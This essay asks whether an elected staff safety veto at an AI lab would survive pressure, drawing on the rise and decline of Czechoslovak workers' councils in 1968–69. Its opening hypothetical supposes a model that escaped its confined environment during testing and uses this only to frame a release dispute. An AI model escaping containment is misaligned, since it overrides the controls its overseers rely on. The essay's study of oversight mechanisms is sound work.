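# Could workers' councils protect an AI lab's safety veto? The Czechoslovak councils of 1968–69 as a test case

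## What a safety veto is and what would make it robust

A safety veto gives its holder the right to stop or delay the release or use of an AI model on safety grounds, and others in the firm cannot simply ignore it. An executive, a board or a trust can hold one. In a staff veto, the holders are employees elected by their colleagues or chosen by lottery. Elected workers' councils in Czechoslovakia gained comparable rights over their enterprises in 1968 and lost them within about a year and a half, so they are a useful test of whether a staff veto at an AI lab would last.

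Suppose a lab has finished a model and plans to sell access to it within days. A nine-member committee elected by the technical staff votes six to three to hold the model back because it escaped its confined environment during testing. The chief executive thinks the fault is minor and wants to fix it after launch. The investors are counting on the revenue, and a government department that wants to use the model is pressing for delivery. Whether the lab releases the model depends on what kind of right the committee holds and what the other parties can do to overcome its decision.

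Labs already make such decisions. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a pause on some of its work, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described both OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases or giving models to selected partners first. Technical staff influence these decisions by doing the work, but according to Brookings' *Researchers united*, perhaps no employee can stop a release alone.

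### Being told, being asked and deciding

The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC* (2002) defines the weaker rights of information and consultation. Information means that the employer gives employee representatives the data they need to examine a subject. Consultation means "the exchange of views and establishment of dialogue". The representatives can meet the employer, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply. On substantial changes to work organisation or contracts, the talks must also aim at agreement, but the two sides do not have to reach it. If the committee of nine had only these rights, the chief executive could answer its objection in writing and then launch the model. It is doubtful that even the duty to consult would apply, since it covers jobs, work organisation and contracts, and selling a new model to customers may affect none of them.

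A decision right is the power to settle a matter. If the committee has one, the release cannot properly go ahead without its agreement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that people who can only warn, audit or recommend do not have control. It adds that authority is not enough without information, independence and time. Time matters most when a decision is irreversible. A lab cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, once it has published them.

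Consultation may even do harm if it passes for restraint. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a paper on military uses of AI, describes organisations that document their "due consideration" of a danger and then treat the document as a substitute for changing the decision. The paper illustrates the value of a veto with a toy model that divides responsibility equally among the actors in a chain, then discounts each share by the chance that they all coordinate. With the default values, six actors and a 95 percent chance of coordination for each one after the first, about 13 percent of the responsibility is enforceable. The model assumes that a binding veto raises this figure to 100 percent, so we would still need to know how far a real veto falls short.

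Some arrangements lie between consultation and a decision right. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only report dissent from channels that must resolve it. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews a technical objection, and the dissenter can appeal. The dissenter gets a useful hearing from someone other than the boss, but still does not make the decision.

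### Stopping a release and delaying it

Constitutional law classifies vetoes by how hard they are to override. Nobody can override an absolute veto, not even a unanimous legislature (ConstitutionNet, *Absolute Veto*). A suspensive veto can only delay a bill, because it sends the bill back to parliament, where the same majority that passed it can pass it again (ConstitutionNet, *Suspensive Veto*). Many presidential vetoes fall between the two, because overriding them normally takes a supermajority (Bulmer 2017, *Presidential Veto Powers*).

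Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas, includes a clear example of a veto that delays. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within the hour. A longer pause would need the approval of increasingly senior people, with a board making the final decision. The proposal also includes a stronger consent rule, under which the project could continue past fixed checkpoints only if a supermajority of the board voted for it. If the board did nothing, the project would stay stopped. This rule shifts the burden of acting from the objectors to the people who want to proceed.

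The value of a delay depends on who makes the final decision. If the chief executive does, the committee of nine has little more than consultation with a waiting period. If an independent body does, and the model stays locked in the meantime, a delay might be nearly as good as a decision right. The delay would force management to produce its evidence, and the fault might be fixable before the ruling.

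A veto can also work without anyone using it. Bulmer notes that legislators sometimes moderate a bill because they expect the president to reject it, and a lab's managers might likewise do more safety work early to avoid a vote they could lose. But Bulmer warns that overly strong checks can paralyse a government and invite coups, coercion or bribery. Similarly, though less dramatically, a lab executive who can never win under the rules has more reason to evade them.

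Both forms of veto differ from a right to refuse one's own work. In *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, such a right lets an individual stop working but does not halt the project.

### Councils, unions and board seats

Several kinds of body represent employees, and their names are easy to confuse.

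| Body | What it is | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' council | A body that employees elect and that takes part in managing the enterprise | Management questions, which in Czechoslovakia included who ran the enterprise |
| Works council | A body that employees elect and that has legal rights against the employer, but does not manage the firm | Only those matters on which the law requires its agreement |
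| Union | An organisation of workers who join it | Nothing in the firm by itself; it bargains with the employer and can call strikes where the law allows |
| Employee seat on a board | A representative who sits alongside the shareholders' representatives | One vote on whatever comes before the board |

Codetermination is the legal rule that certain decisions need the agreement or participation of employee representatives. Germany restricts it by requiring the bodies set up under the Works Constitution Act to resolve conflicts without industrial action, according to Max-EuP 2012's *European Works Council*, an entry in a Max Planck encyclopedia. A union can still strike, but it may first need recognition, the legal status that obliges an employer to bargain with it. European Works Councils, which exist in some multinational companies, are weaker than their name suggests because the law behind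 them provides for information and consultation, according to the European Parliament's *Workers’ right to information, consultation and participation*.

Board seats often give workers less power than they seem to. Employees of large German companies can elect half the members of the supervisory board, but Ferreras (2025) notes in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* that the shareholders' side chooses the chair, who has the deciding vote. Ferreras therefore proposes that AI firms have a second chamber, elected by the staff, which would have to agree to the main strategic decisions. *Towards a right to shape AI* (2026), by the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, draws on a report that Ferreras co-wrote for the Spanish government and grades firms on a similar idea. Its scale runs from 0, where workers have at most one board seat, to 5, where they have all the votes,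 with half the votes earning a 3. The committee sees real consent only from level 4, where a decision needs a separate majority of the workers' representatives.

The committee also wants works councils to have a veto over AI systems that employers introduce, for instance to recruit or monitor staff. Such a veto could cover a lab's internal use of its own model, but probably not the sale of that model to customers.

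### Six questions to ask of any veto

Two vetoes with the same wording can differ a great deal in practice. The answers to six questions account for much of the difference.

1. Where does the right come from? It may rest on custom, company policy, contract or statute. Whoever wrote a company policy can usually rewrite it, and competition supplies a motive: *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut, which puts voluntary commitments under constant strain. A contract binds only its signatories, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a lab facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. A statute binds the unwilling too, for as long as it stays in force.

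2. What does it cover? A release decision makes a model available to customers, to the public or for the lab's own internal use. A veto over sales alone would miss the last of these, although Hastings-Woodhouse argues that catastrophic risks could arise during internal use or even in training. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of another gap, a list of triggers so narrow that the stop never applies.

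3. Who can trigger it, and by what majority? At Toyota any worker on the production line can pull a cord that stops the line. If one employee can stop a lab, one mistaken or hostile employee can stop it too. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some risk of sabotage and limits it by requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour. A high majority reduces that risk but makes the veto easier to defeat. Had the committee of nine needed seven votes, its three dissenters would have been enough to release the model.

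4. What happens if someone ignores it? A court might block the release or fine the firm, or the staff might strike. It is also possible that nothing would happen, in which case the veto amounts to an opinion. Even for information and consultation, the EU directive requires member states to provide sanctions and a way to enforce the rights.

5. Who can remove or replace the holders? Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Elected staff do badly on this test unless a rule protects them, since their employer pays them and can dismiss or reassign them. Management also does the hiring, and so over time it shapes the electorate.

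6. Who controls the information they need? The EU directive allows member states to excuse an employer from sharing information that would seriously harm the business, subject to review by a court or public authority. The expert committee would have firms pay for two outside experts a year to advise employee representatives on AI and other matters. A lab's technical staff start from a better position, because some of them run the safety tests. Still, a lab can confine the results to a small team.

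### Who presses on a veto, and how

A veto is robust if it still works when people who dislike its use put pressure on it. A robust veto can still be unwise. Because a veto protects the status quo, careless use of a robust one could keep a useful and harmless model off the market for months.

At a lab the pressure can come from management, investors or the state. Management usually starts with the advantage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve companies and found that in most cases the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to proceed. Investors can complain to management and vote on shareholder resolutions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of research on AI corporate governance. They can also decline to put in more money. The state makes the law, and it may also be a customer.

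Competition adds to the pressure against a veto. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had acknowledged that no lab can afford to slow down alone. The committee of nine would hear that argument from every side, and it is a serious one. If a rival releases a similar model the following week, the veto will have cost the firm money and may have done very little for safety.

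Opponents can defeat a veto in five ways. They can override it, as when management releases the model anyway or a government orders the release. They can rewrite the rule, as when a board amends the policy, investors make the amendment a condition of new funding, or a parliament repeals the statute. They can replace the people who hold the veto, or those who appoint them. They can withhold information, so that the committee never learns of a fault and never votes. Or they can bypass the firm: a government can buy from a rival, investors can fund one, and managers can move the model to an affiliate where the veto does not apply. Withholding information and bypassing the firm both leave the veto formally intact, so it would appear to be working to anyone who read only the rules.

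For this reason, the text of a rule is poor evidence of robustness. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that a stop nobody has used or tested is only a claim. They cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. The Czechoslovak councils are informative because they met determined opposition, and we can trace which rights they lost and in what order.

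They did so in a planned economy, where the state owned the enterprises and directed production, and there were no private investors to satisfy. That is a large difference from an AI lab, but overriding a decision, changing a rule or removing the people who apply it does not require a planned economy. One failure can show which weaknesses mattered once the pressure came, though not that staff vetoes fail in general. The later cases from Germany, Sweden and the AI labs help test how far those lessons apply to a private company.

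## How the Czechoslovak councils won decision rights in 1968

Until the reforms of the 1960s, the director of a Czechoslovak enterprise answered only to people higher up. The state owned the enterprise, the national government appointed the director, and the Communist Party controlled the government. Planners set each enterprise's output targets. The director had wide personal authority inside the enterprise, under a Soviet principle called one-man management. Dolack's *Workers' Councils in the Prague Spring* (2018) reports that a factory could meet its target with goods that ended up on the scrap heap, because planners measured output by volume. It also reports that directors faced penalties for missing the target, so they asked for more raw material than they needed, and other factories ran short.

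Growth slowed in the early 1960s and the third five-year plan fell apart. A group of economists under Ota Šik, who headed the Economics Institute of the Academy of Sciences, proposed that enterprises should act for themselves in a market, keeping the rewards of success and bearing the costs of failure, even bankruptcy. The party's Central Committee approved the idea in January 1965, but officials applied it slowly and in part. Sommer's thesis *Mocné dělnictvo* (2025), which draws on party and company archives, gives an example. The government grouped enterprises into "production-economic units" that were meant to replace certain ministries, but it kept the ministries as well, so the reform added a layer of officials.

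The economists had also left open who would run an enterprise once it could make its own decisions, and who would hold that person to account. A director who no longer answered to a ministry might answer to nobody. A council was one solution, and reformers took it up before most workers had asked for it.

They got their chance in January 1968, when Alexander Dubček replaced Antonín Novotný as first secretary, the party's highest office. By April a new government was in place, with Šik as the deputy prime minister in charge of economic reform. The new leaders relaxed and then ended censorship, and even the party's daily, *Rudé právo*, printed arguments about who should run the factories.

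### The works councils of 1945

Many people remembered the works councils that employees across the country had formed at the end of the Second World War. Those councils helped install temporary administrators in firms whose owners were Germans, Hungarians or collaborators, and pressed for nationalisation. On 24 October 1945 President Edvard Beneš signed decrees that nationalised almost 80 percent of industrial capacity, and another that gave the councils legal status.

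That decree also narrowed their powers. Dolack writes that union leaders had first called on the councils to "control" production and management. Under the decree, the councils could supervise management and had a say in hiring and firing. Management had to consult them about production plans but remained responsible for the enterprise. Employees also chose a third of the members of the boards that ran enterprises. Sommer found that the councils often went beyond what the decree allowed.

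The councils lost their independence through their election rules, well before they were abolished. The Communist Party first won control of the central council of the ROH, the country's single trade union organisation. The decree had put the union's local branches in charge of the works council elections. Each branch drew up one list of candidates, which employees could only accept or reject as a whole. A list needed 80 percent of the votes, but if it failed twice, the union branch would appoint a substitute body, so a vote against the list achieved nothing. When the elections were finally held in 1947, many employees who belonged to no party stayed away, which made the 80 percent easier to reach.

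Sommer's records from Avia, a maker of aircraft and motor vehicles in Prague, show how much control the union already had in 1946. At a meeting that June, Avia's delegates objected that the company-wide council could not pass resolutions because nobody from the central union council was present. The members voted anyway but had to send the result to the union for approval.

A law of 1948 merged the works councils into the union branches. Dolack says they were disbanded in 1949, when the government introduced one-man management under heavy pressure from Moscow. The 1945 decree formally remained in force until 1959, long after it had stopped giving anyone power. Reformers in 1968 saw the whole period before 1948 as a model, although the councils had been truly independent for only a short part of it.

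### Three models and a third of the seats

The task of working out who should run an enterprise fell to management experts at the State Commission for Management and Organisation. The authorities rejected their first two drafts, but *Rudé právo* began to discuss the ideas in March 1968, and the experts went back to them. Their text was often unclear. In some passages they gave the council a merely advisory role and in others they rejected such a role. They did prefer that management should answer to a body inside the enterprise and not to a state office. According to Sommer, they debated three models of what that body could do:

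- In a symbolic model, the council would watch over management but decide nothing, and the state would go on appointing the managers.
- In a middle model, the council would appoint and dismiss the director and other top managers, distribute the profit and oversee management.
- In a broad model, the council would also settle long-term financial and commercial policy, large reorganisations, the direction of investment, changes in what the enterprise produced and even its sale.

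The symbolic model had little support even inside the commission, and Dolack reports that most opinion gravitated to the middle one. The difference between the middle and broad models matters for any staff veto. The middle model gives a council a decision right over people, so it can dismiss a director who builds the wrong factory but cannot stop the construction. Under the broad model, the council can itself decide whether to build the factory. The middle powers may be enough if the director fears dismissal and the damage is reversible, but they protect poorly against a single irreversible decision.

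How much these powers would help employees depended on who sat on the council. Under a widely supported proposal, employees would elect only a third of the members. Another third would be outside experts, for instance from universities and research institutes, and the rest would represent the enterprise's management, its customers or the state as its founder. On a council of twelve, the other eight members could then have appointed a director whom all four elected by employees opposed.

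The proposal had serious arguments behind it. The enterprise belonged to society as a whole, and its employees might favour their own wages over everyone else's interests. After years in which the party had handed out posts for loyalty, many reformers also believed that the economy needed expertise above all and feared that councils of unqualified workers would ruin it. Opponents thought the proposal would replace one elite with another. The philosopher Robert Kalivoda, for instance, warned against rule by managers and called for self-management in the enterprises. Josef Smrkovský, one of the leading reformers in the party, told the Central Committee in April that he was surprised to find workers dissatisfied with a third of the seats.

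Šik appears to have changed his position on this question. Dolack and Sommer both write that he first preferred the one-third rule. But at a meeting of the Czechoslovak Economic Society in May 1968, he rejected councils with a majority of central appointees and asked for a decisive share of members elected directly by the workers. These councils would hire and dismiss directors. Šik wanted to replace managers who owed their posts to political connections, and the officials who had appointed those managers were unlikely to remove them. In later memoirs he denied ever having supported the more technocratic plan, but Sommer cites a 1963 text in which Šik wrote that workers had too little knowledge and too long a working day to take much part in management.

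### What the party promised in April

On 5 April 1968 the Central Committee of the Communist Party of Czechoslovakia adopted an Action Programme, which set out its plans for a more democratic socialism. The programme argued that employees should be able to influence decisions in their enterprises because the economic reform would make them bear the consequences of good and bad management. It therefore called for "democratic bodies" in enterprises, which would appoint the managers and hold them accountable for their overall results. These bodies would be part of enterprise management, separate from the unions. They would combine elected employees with outsiders who represented the interests of society and brought expertise.

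The party committed itself to little else. It did not fix employees' share of the seats, and it left the bodies' further powers to a later statute, which was to draw on "certain traditions" of the works councils of 1945–48. It also said that nothing in the plan reduced the "indivisible authority and responsibility" of the leading executives. It is hard to see how both promises could hold if, for example, a council opposed an investment that the director wanted.

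Sommer suspects that the party left the councils' powers open because strong councils might threaten its leading role. At a party presidium meeting on 21 March, Jaromír Dolanský had said that self-government should grow under a single leading party, and had openly worried that the combination would run into trouble. Dolack quotes a resolution of 1 June in which the Central Committee admitted that people had taken up this part of the programme "only slowly, partially and with doubts and hesitation".

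By then, pressure from employees had grown. Local union branches and party cells had demanded the removal of the old union leaders, who lost their posts in March. Employees went on strike against incompetent managers, and in at least two enterprises they forced the director to resign.

### The June guidelines

The government approved provisional guidelines for the councils on 6 June 1968 but published them only on 30 June, because the lower levels of the unions were still discussing them. A law on the socialist enterprise was to follow within months and settle what the guidelines left open. Sommer sets out the main clauses.

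Employees would elect a council of 10 to 30 members from among themselves. Top managers could not stand for election. This was a large advance on the one-third rule and, in that respect, a victory for Šik.

Enterprises with complex technology or difficult markets were to fill 10 to 30 percent of council seats with outside experts. Where the state had an exceptional strategic interest, state bodies or the main customers could appoint up to another 20 percent. Sommer reads these clauses as permitting anything from a council made up entirely of employees to one where they were in the minority, but the percentages would have left employees with at least half the seats. At the maximum shares, a council of 30 would have had nine experts, six appointees and 15 employees. The employees could have blocked a proposal by voting together, but would have needed at least one other member's vote to pass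 one.

The council's most important decision right was electing the director and the management. Previously, the government had appointed the director.

The council could remove a director only in extreme cases, such as breaches of the law or mismanagement that had seriously damaged the enterprise's finances. Ignoring the council's advice was not grounds for dismissal. The council therefore had much more influence when it appointed a director than it did afterwards.

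Appointing or dismissing a director required the agreement of the superior body, which at that time was the production-economic unit. Dolack describes the council's right as one of nominating directors, which seems fair given this requirement. The council and the superior body could each refuse the other's candidate.

The council set the managers' salaries and bonuses. Since it could seldom dismiss them, pay was probably its best means of influencing them between appointments.

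*Associations.* The council also decided which groupings of enterprises its enterprise would join. Higher officials worked through these groupings, so this right could have reduced their control over the enterprise.

The council could veto a large investment project by a two-thirds majority. This clause comes closest of all to a safety veto, because it let employees' representatives stop a particular decision without removing the person who had made it. But employees could not have reached that majority by themselves where outsiders held half the seats. The clause also covered only investment, so a council could not use it against a dangerous product or process unless the objection concerned a large project.

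On most other matters the council gave advice, or had to share the decision with another part of the enterprise or with the management above it. Dolack notes that councils did not have the final say on economic decisions, and that the government did not provide for assemblies of the whole workforce.

The guidelines were thus close to the commission's middle model, but with a weaker power of dismissal and one element of the broad model, the investment veto. They gave the councils real decision rights, but the most valuable one depended on the consent of the officials whose influence the reform was meant to reduce.

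The legal basis was weaker still, because the government had issued the guidelines by resolution, as a temporary measure, and any government could withdraw them in the same way. The guidelines also allowed employees to found a council on only three dates: the day after publication, 1 October 1968 and 1 January 1969.

### What the factories and the unions wanted

In the spring, employees at the Wilhelm Pieck works of ČKD, a large engineering company in Prague, formed a preparatory committee for self-management without waiting for the government. The committee wanted the council to appoint and dismiss the director, decide on investments, approve long-term plans and set the workers' share of the profit. One of its members, Rudolf Slánský Jr., publicly rejected any majority of outsiders or managers on the council. The committee also declared itself completely independent of the unions.

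The works' draft statute went furthest in giving power to ordinary employees. LeftEast's *The forgotten workers' control movement of Prague Spring* (2016) describes its main rules. Everyone who had worked there for at least three months, except the director, belonged to a workers' assembly, the highest body, which made all fundamental decisions. The assembly elected the council by secret ballot and could recall its members. The council carried out the assembly's decisions, managed the plant and hired the director after a panel made up mostly of employees had examined the candidates. Council members served staggered terms. According to Dolack, the ČKD proposal also limited how long anyone could serve, to prevent "professional council members".

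These rules dealt with several weaknesses of the guidelines. No superior body had to approve the director, and outsiders had no seats on the council. The power of recall protected employees against a council that grew too close to management. But it could also have made the council timid, because a council that vetoed a profitable project would have had to face an assembly whose bonuses depended on the profit.

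Employees at the Škoda works in Plzeň, another of the country's biggest enterprises, did much the same. Sommer reports that the councils at both works gained powers over how income was divided between pay and profit, and over the enterprise's internal organisation, which the government had left to management. Other enterprises later used the two as models.

Managers sometimes drafted such plans too. In June the management of Avia proposed a council that would appoint and dismiss the director, set the director's pay and decide which associations the enterprise joined. The plan would have given the council more control over management's own posts than the government required, but no veto over investment and development, on which it could only give its opinion.

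The unions wanted councils but also wanted power over them. In a document adopted at a union conference in June and published in the union newspaper *Práce* on 5 July, they claimed the right to organise the elections, select the candidates and comment on the choice of director. They also claimed a suspensive veto, which would let them delay important council decisions but not block them permanently. Sommer judges that these powers together would at times have placed the unions above the councils.

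The unions' position on the councils' powers fell between those of the government and ČKD. According to Dolack's summary of their July proposals, employees would elect a majority of each council, and the council would have the final say on hiring and dismissing the director, the director's salary, and whether the enterprise merged or split. The council would only advise on planning, wages and accounts. The unions issued these proposals as recommendations because they expected a period of trial and error.

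A union check was defensible because a council that ran an enterprise was in some respects an employer, and employees might need protection from their own representatives. A delay would have given both sides time to negotiate. But the union's claim to select the candidates repeated the arrangement that had ruined the works councils in 1947. The claim was less alarming in the summer of 1968, when the union had new leaders who supported the reform, but it would become alarming again if they lost their posts. In practice the two bodies mostly cooperated. Nearly all employees belonged to the union, and no other organisation of workers was strong enough to set up councils across the country.

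### Granted or taken

Historians disagree about who was responsible for the councils. Dolack calls them "a grassroots initiative from below" and contrasts them with Yugoslavia's councils, which the state started. This account draws on earlier histories and published collections of documents. The evidence for it includes the strikes against directors, the many local resolutions, and the rules employees wrote at ČKD and Škoda, which went well beyond anything the government offered.

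Šlouf, in *Samosprávný socialismus v československém průmyslu, 1968–1969* (2020), draws nearly the opposite conclusion from research in central and, above all, company archives. He argues that the councils entered Czechoslovak industry through the government's resolution of June 1968, and that they grew out of experts' debates about the economy, as a by-product of the reform, not out of a movement for emancipation. He accepts that a large majority of industrial employees supported them, because they promised fewer bureaucrats and an end to appointments through connections.

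Sommer, who used the archives of the party leadership and of Avia, also regards the councils as essentially a project from above, but allows for more exceptions, such as ČKD. Sommer finds that some directors used a council to strengthen themselves against the ministries, and some managers saw it as a route to promotion. In March 1968 Avia's workers were still sceptical of the reform. One workshop foreman told the company newspaper that people would follow any politics that let them live well. A law thesis, *Rady pracujících* (2011), takes a middle position, saying that the councils arose "in some measure spontaneously" and that the government's guidelines were meant to steer them.

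The order of events supports Šlouf and Sommer's account of where the idea came from, because the commission had discussed councils and the party had endorsed them before the committee at ČKD published its plans in June. Dolack's own figures also somewhat weaken the claim that the movement came from below. Unions convened about two-thirds of the councils and local party branches convened most of the others, and both belonged to the official structure. But union branches had just helped to bring down their own national leaders, so they were hardly acting on orders from above.

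Only about 20 councils existed by late August, but that is weak evidence of low demand, because anyone who missed the first founding date in July had to wait until October. The archives are also an imperfect guide, because officials and managers produced most of the files, which probably record resolutions more reliably than talk on the shop floor. Published manifestos have the opposite bias, since the most committed people wrote them.

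Experts and party reformers most likely proposed the councils and permitted them, while employees in a few large works developed the most ambitious versions. Šik changed his mind in May amid strikes and open debate, so pressure from below may also have shaped the guidelines, though nobody has shown that it caused his change of mind.

Sommer's comparison with Poland and Yugoslavia suggests that a right employees take for themselves is not always safer than one the state grants, even though a government can change its mind and people who fought for a right may fight to keep it. In Poland, councils sprang up in the factories in 1956 and the authorities recognised them afterwards. The leadership soon placed them under a new body that also included the unions and the party, and they lost their influence. In Yugoslavia, after the break with Stalin, the state created councils by decree in 1949 and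 gave them strong powers by law in 1950. They lasted for nearly as long as the country did. Yugoslavia's leaders needed the councils to show that they had their own form of socialism, while Poland's leaders had no such need. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest asking whether the people who could abolish a right still gain something from it.

The dispute also affects what we can learn from the Czechoslovak case about a staff veto at an AI lab. If the councils' rights were mainly granted to them, their defeat resembles that of a veto which a sympathetic chief executive introduces and a successor removes. Their defeat is more discouraging if workers mainly won those rights themselves, because then even a movement with its own strength failed. Either way, when Soviet-led troops invaded on the night of 20 August 1968, the councils' legal protection consisted of a provisional resolution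 by the government and the promise of a law still in preparation.

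## What the councils did, and how they lost their rights

The invasion of August 1968 did not close the workers' councils, and employees founded most of them after the troops had arrived. The troops occupied broadcasters, newspapers and party offices but, as Dolack notes, left the factories alone. Fisera, in *The Workers' Councils*, argues that the invasion froze reform at the top of the party and the state, which left more room for a movement in the workplaces until Dubček fell in April 1969.

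The reasons for founding a council also changed. In the spring, most supporters had wanted better management and fewer bureaucrats. After the August invasion, Sommer finds, some saw a council as a way to resist the central officials who were regaining power, and others founded one to show their enterprise's support for Dubček's leadership. In a poll that the union newspaper *Práce* published a week before the invasion, 53 percent of respondents already favoured setting up councils and about a tenth opposed it.

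### From 20 councils to about 300

Published counts of the councils seem to conflict, mainly because some include preparatory committees, the groups that organised a council's first election.

| Date | Number | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Late August 1968 | About 20 | Working councils |
| End of 1968 | About 50 | Working councils; hundreds of other enterprises had preparatory committees |
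| January 1969 | About 120 | Working councils, in enterprises with over 800,000 employees |
| 9–10 January 1969 | 190 | Councils and preparatory committees at a conference in Plzeň |
| End of June 1969 | About 300 | Working councils; there were another 150 preparatory committees |
| Autumn 1969 | About 12 | Councils that still existed, by the Communist Party's own account |

The number of councils probably jumped from 50 to 120 around the new year because the last founding date in the June guidelines was 1 January 1969. The count also depends on which date is treated as a council's founding. Avia in Prague, for example, adopted its council's statute on 1 October 1968 and scheduled the election for 29 October, but the ministry's approval took effect only on 1 January.

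The 190 enterprises at the Plzeň conference outnumbered the 120 councils that existed that month because many of the enterprises did not yet have a council. According to Sommer, nearly half did. That is fewer than a hundred, so most of the 120 councils must have sent delegates.

The peak number of councils is less certain. Sommer gives about 300 for the end of June 1969. Dolack reports the same number as an estimate in *Práce*, but elsewhere says only that there were "more than 200". Their agreement on 300 is weak confirmation because both rely heavily on the same earlier research.

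In January 1969, the councils represented 800,000 employees in only 120 enterprises, an average of more than 6,000 each. LeftEast puts this at about a sixth of the country's workers. Nearly three-quarters of the councils were in industry. Only about 5 percent were in Slovakia, where the main demand of 1968 was for a federation of two equal republics.

The number of councils grew fast but fell short of the plans. In the summer of 1968, people had expected up to 350 by the end of the year. Sommer says the shortfall was mostly because the government kept postponing the enterprise bill, the promised law on the socialist enterprise. Many enterprises preferred to wait until they knew what a council could legally do.

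### Who sat on the councils

Employees took the elections seriously. Dolack cites a study of 95 enterprises in which 83 percent of eligible employees voted. About 70 percent of the people they elected were technical staff or middle managers, although most voters were probably manual workers. In union elections, by contrast, workers generally chose people like themselves. They seem to have thought that overseeing an enterprise required specialists, but that fellow workers could best defend their wages.

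About 29 percent of council members had a university education, compared with about 20 percent of state-appointed directors. This counts against the warnings made in the spring that councils of unqualified workers would ruin the economy. Employees did not need seats reserved for experts in order to elect them.

Šlouf found that most council members were middle-aged men from the technical professions. Fisera writes that the least privileged workers, including the unskilled, many women and the young, stayed largely outside the movement. Members were elected for four years, and Dolack reports that some observers feared the technicians would drift away from the shop floor or steer decisions to their own benefit. Others expected later elections to make the membership more balanced, but no council lasted long enough to hold one.

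About 52 percent of council members belonged to the Communist Party, compared with about 12 percent of the population. At the Škoda works in Plzeň the share was two-thirds. Sommer thinks voters cared about competence and paid little attention to party membership, which is plausible, since most people with careers in management would have joined. But party members were obliged to follow the resolutions of higher party bodies. In many councils the communist members met privately beforehand to agree how to vote, and superiors who had once issued binding orders now gave spoken advice. The communists did not always get their way, but the party had a means of influencing the councils that no statute mentioned.

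### Choosing managers at Škoda

The councils had their clearest effect on appointments. Instead of accepting the party's choices, many enterprises held open competitions in which candidates had to show that they were qualified. Šlouf treats these competitions as the best example of a working compromise between the councils and the enterprises' party branches. The councils respected the branches' political views, and the branches accepted the councils' judgement of professional ability.

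Škoda tested that compromise. It employed nearly 50,000 people, filled important orders for the Soviet Union and had supplied Czechoslovakia with many senior officials. Its employees elected a council in September 1968, and the council set out to choose a new director by open competition. The council also wanted competitions for the other top management posts, but the party organisations wanted to place their own people, and the two sides stopped cooperating. The dispute took up almost half a year of the council's roughly 14 months.

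Sommer concludes that the party could no longer simply impose its candidates, which was new, but that the new procedure was desperately ineffective at filling posts compared with the old one. The second judgement seems a little harsh, since the old procedure was quick only because nobody could object. Still, the right to decide appointments is worth less if the other side can delay every appointment for months, and the delay suited the people who were waiting for the political climate to change.

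### The cautious council at Avia

Avia's council was probably more typical. Employees elected 24 of its 30 members by secret ballot, roughly one for every 300 staff, and the other six represented the bank, the customers and outside experts. Employees could vote after a year at Avia and stand for election after five. A majority of all employees could recall a member.

Avia's election rules, modelled on Škoda's, were thus about as democratic, but its council had much less power. Both councils dealt with nearly the same subjects, including development plans, investment, the use of profits and the choice of director, but Škoda's had the final say on them, while Avia's could only give an opinion. If Avia's director disagreed, he had to explain why, and if the council still objected, he could go ahead anyway.

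The council at Avia therefore had a right to be consulted but no right to make decisions. This was less than the June guidelines permitted, and less than Avia's own management had proposed that month, when it wanted the council to appoint and dismiss the director. The statute described the council as experimental and its own rules as provisional until parliament passed the enterprise bill. The reason it gave was that, until then, the director alone was legally responsible for the enterprise. That reason deserves some weight, because a director in that position could fairly object to being bound by the votes of people who had no legal responsibility.

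The council worked conscientiously within these limits. At its first approved session, from 10 to 12 February 1969, it mostly gathered information about the enterprise to inform later decisions. Its chairman, V. Kyncl, said that parliament might change the bill but would not reduce the councils to production committees, by which he meant bodies that dealt with late deliveries and staff shortages. At the next session, from 21 to 23 May, the members discussed the long-term development plan and what Avia would make in 1970. They arranged to meet again at the end of September, but Avia's newspaper did not mention the council in the months that followed, and Sommer assumes that the meeting never took place.

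Sommer judges that the Avia council never took a significant measure or made a decision of its own. He regards it as typical, and Škoda and the ČKD works in Prague as exceptions. If he is right, many of the 300 councils had few decision rights to lose and were waiting for rights they expected the law to grant.

### No recorded veto and no recorded dismissal

There seems to be no record of any council using the veto that the June guidelines gave it over large investment projects, or of any council removing a director. Strikes had forced out directors earlier in 1968, but Dolack's account of those strikes mentions no council. These findings are provisional because, as Sommer points out, few historians have worked in the archives of individual enterprises, where an example may yet turn up.

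Several things could explain the silence. Most councils existed for less than a year, and large investment projects are infrequent. The guidelines also made both vetoes and dismissals difficult, and some councils had only just begun to choose a director. Directors may also have dropped some projects because they expected a council to object, though neither Sommer nor Dolack describes a case.

We do not know whether a director would have obeyed a veto, whether the ministry would have found a way round it, or whether employees would have defended it when their bonuses were at stake. We would most like to know these things before giving staff a veto over model releases. We can learn much more from the Czechoslovak case about how a council can lose its rights than about how it would use them.

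### The first attempt to stop the councils

The councils lost their most important allies in government soon after the invasion. Šik, who was in Belgrade, resigned under pressure through the embassy there. Josef Smrkovský, who chaired the parliament, was then almost their only committed supporter in the leadership. The prime minister, Oldřich Černík, had never been keen on self-management. In September 1968 he began describing the councils as an experiment that the government would assess before deciding how to proceed.

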